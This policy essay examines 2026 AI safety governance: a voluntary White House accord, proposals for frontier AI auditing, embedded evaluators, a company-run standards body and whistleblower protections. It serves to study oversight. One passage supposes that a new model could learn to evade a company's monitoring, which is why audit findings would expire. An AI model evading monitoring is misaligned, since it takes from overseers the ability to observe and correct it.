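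Like the White House commitments of 2023, the accord has no legal force. National Law Review points out that it imposes no penalties and puts no agency in charge of compliance. It sets no qualifications or tests of independence for auditors, does not require anyone to publish their reports, and does not specify what a board committee must do about a serious finding. A company could hire an auditor, receive a damning report, keep it private and release the model without clearly breaking the accord. But it might face a deception claim if it then told the public that it had passed the audit.

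The accord initially had no deadlines. Officials and the signatories agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for introducing the controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have its independent board committee meet to review compliance.

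These dates make the accord easier to test, but some companies can meet them without changing much. Four outside organisations were already examining OpenAI's systems, and METR was examining Anthropic's. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published two weeks before the meeting, described a board committee that oversees the company's safety decisions. The accord is more likely to have caused a change at a company that had none of these arrangements. Alphabet is especially worth watching because in 2024 its board's audit committee had no explicit duty to oversee AI.

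The government has kept some of its own work on AI private. In August, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that this had annoyed smaller laboratories. The accord says that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". A federal AI task force, which Trump announced on 4 October, has 120 days to report on risks and opportunities, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (Crowell & Moring, 2026). Its report would be due around 1 February 2027, a day after the accord's last deadline.

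### What would an external auditor examine?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits that would address much of what the accord left open. Auditors would verify a company's claims about safety and security, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour by models, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots.

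Brundage and colleagues argue that an auditor should examine the whole company, not just a finished model, because a model can do harm before it is released. For example, OpenAI claimed in November that it monitors all internal deployments in which models use tools. An evaluator who tested only the released model could not check this, but an auditor could ask for a list of internal deployments, compare it with the monitoring logs to look for gaps, and interview the staff who receive the alerts. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to see how a company allocates its computing power, which would help settle whether OpenAI kept its promise of 20% for alignment research.

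They define four AI Assurance Levels for how much confidence an audit deserves. At level 1, the best current practice, the auditor still relies heavily on information from the company and draws conclusions mostly about particular systems. Level 2, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, involves more non-public information, less trust in the company's statements and a broader look at the organisation. At level 4 an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither level 3 nor level 4 is feasible yet, so an auditor could still miss something that a company deliberately hid.

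Audits also go out of date. An auditor might find in September that a company's monitoring works, but a new model could learn to evade it in October. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and they want the finding to expire when those conditions change. They would combine regular reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance, with automatic checks and extra reviews after incidents or releases.

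An auditor that the company selects and pays has a reason to please it. The proposed remedies include disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period before people move between auditors and developers. Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors" like the board that Congress created in 2002 to oversee accountants after scandals such as Enron. Some of them work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain work from an audit requirement, but they also know from experience how little access evaluators usually get.

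### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Amodei promised outside evaluators "permanent, employee-level access", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Altman pledged to match this. Someone who works inside a company can notice things a visitor with a list of questions would miss, such as a test staff quietly dropped. Permanent access should also make it harder for the company to tidy up before an inspection.

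But the pledges leave the companies in control of the arrangement, as the limits on OpenAI's first assessments show. An evaluator with a critical finding may also worry about losing access, since no law obliges the company to invite it back. I think embedded evaluation is a real improvement in what outsiders can learn but a weak means of enforcement, because the evaluators can't stop a release or impose a penalty.

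Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, argue that outside verification should not depend on a company's invitation. They support the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress that would license independent organisations to judge whether companies' frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable limits. The bill would go further than SB 53 because a company could fail the assessment even if it fully followed its framework.

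Hugging Face's own security team noticed the attack on its systems, so the claim that the public knows about the summer's hacking incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them is too strong in that case. It fits Anthropic's case better, because Anthropic found its three incidents months later, when it went back through its records. An embedded evaluator might have missed them too, though a duty to review the logs regularly would have given it a better chance of catching them.

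### A standards body run by the companies

Outside verifiers need standards to apply, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body to write them, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies hoped to start it by early 2027, without government oversight.

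According to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese account of the same report, SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, accredit auditors, and specify how laboratories should carry out the safety promises they have already made. This last task could be the most useful, because a common definition of "acceptable" risk, or of a "release", would have prevented several of the disputes over Google's and OpenAI's models.

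*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies are modelling the authority, SAFA, on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. But most American brokerage firms that deal with the public must by law belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel them and answers to a federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission. SAFA as planned would have no such regulator behind it, and a company that disliked its standards could presumably leave. In that respect it would resemble the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme more than FINRA.

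The companies had originally wanted to work with the government, and officials had drafted an executive order to create a public-private regulator. According to 李, the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed it, and the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

SAFA's initial assessments would probably not include Meta or many developers of open models, so some companies with powerful models could remain outside it. Critics also fear that the three largest laboratories could write standards that keep smaller rivals out. Keeping SAFA independent would also be difficult, because few people have the necessary expertise. The possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though they may not have agreed to take part. If Barnes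 joined, she would advise the body that accredits auditors while leading an organisation that might want accreditation.

### Employees as a check

Employees often know about a broken promise before any auditor does. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" about AI risks. They wanted companies to stop using contracts that forbid criticism, to let employees report concerns anonymously to boards, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish people who go public after other channels have failed.

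Under SB 53, a frontier developer may not use a contract to stop employees who work on critical safety risks from reporting a specific and substantial danger, or a breach of the law, to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. A clause like the one in OpenAI's old exit agreements could not lawfully prevent such a report today. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

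The special protection covers only employees who assess or manage these risks, and legislators removed contractors from the bill. An engineer on a product team therefore doesn't qualify, even if they see that nobody has installed a safeguard. California's general whistleblower law may help them, because it protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to the government. Once the law requires a company to follow its framework, ignoring the framework is such a breach, so making the promises binding also protects more of the people who can tell whether the company keeps them.

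Neither law clearly protects someone who goes to a newspaper, although leaks have revealed much of what the public knows about broken promises. On the day of the accord, the New York Times reported on internal emails showing that OpenAI staff had warned about the security of the company's models months before the Hugging Face attack. According to the newspaper, executives still pushed for faster testing without adequate security checks. If this is accurate, staff raised their concerns internally, as a good reporting channel should allow, but executives did not act on them.

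Open letters don't require legal protection, but their effect depends on how much management fears losing the people who sign. Google gave way to its staff over military work in 2018 but not in 2026. Letters also work only on subjects that employees can discuss in public. A company can announce a military contract without revealing secrets, but an engineer who described a flaw in the security of model weights might help someone steal them.

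Groups outside the companies depend on employees for information and also face pressure themselves. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that OpenAI demanded documents from the Midas Project and from Encode, which sponsored SB 53. The demands covered contacts with former OpenAI employees and, in Encode's case, with legislators about the bill. Nathan Calvin of Encode called this intimidation. OpenAI said it was gathering evidence for its lawsuit with Elon Musk and had not opposed SB 53. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and described saying so as a possible risk to his whole career.

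### The case against mandatory rules

Many people who want safer AI have doubts about making these promises compulsory. One fear is that a company will produce the right documents and stop thinking about the danger. Brundage and colleagues share this worry about audits, and the chemical industry's disappointing results with certification support it. The best response is to let auditors choose their own tests and judge results as well as paperwork. This costs more and gives auditors more discretion, which makes their independence even more important.

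Rules may also come too early. Duball reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson considered the proposals in an earlier congressional report on AI "rendered obsolete" by technical progress. SB 53 avoids this problem by letting companies choose their safeguards, and the National Law Review argues that a duty to have effective controls and independent tests would stay relevant longer than a detailed technical rule. But flexible laws also allow weak frameworks. Legislators could reduce this risk by requiring each framework to state who can stop a release and how much risk the company will accept.

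A more serious objection is that SB 53 penalises companies for promising more. A company that delivers nine of ten promised safeguards has broken its framework, even though it has done more than a compliant company that promised and delivered only two. Anthropic's separate, thinner compliance document suggests that companies have noticed this incentive. Legal minimums would also help here, because a company could no longer reduce its legal risk by promising almost nothing.

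Finally, stricter rules could slow progress, delay useful products and give foreign competitors an advantage. OpenAI wrote in November that its new safety requirements "slow the pace of model releases" but give it more confidence to proceed. That is more believable than Huang's claim at the White House in September that there was "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety". Anyone who supports mandatory rules should accept that they will delay some models that would have been harmless.

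How much a law delays companies depends on what it requires. The American laws mostly require large companies to publish documents, report incidents and do what they said they would do, which should delay a careful company very little. A law that made every developer wait for an outside verifier's approval could delay all of them, especially while there are few qualified verifiers. It would also give American companies less reason to race, since none could gain weeks on another by skipping the review. But it would not slow developers in countries without such a law, so the case for requiring approval is stronger if other governments adopt similar rules.
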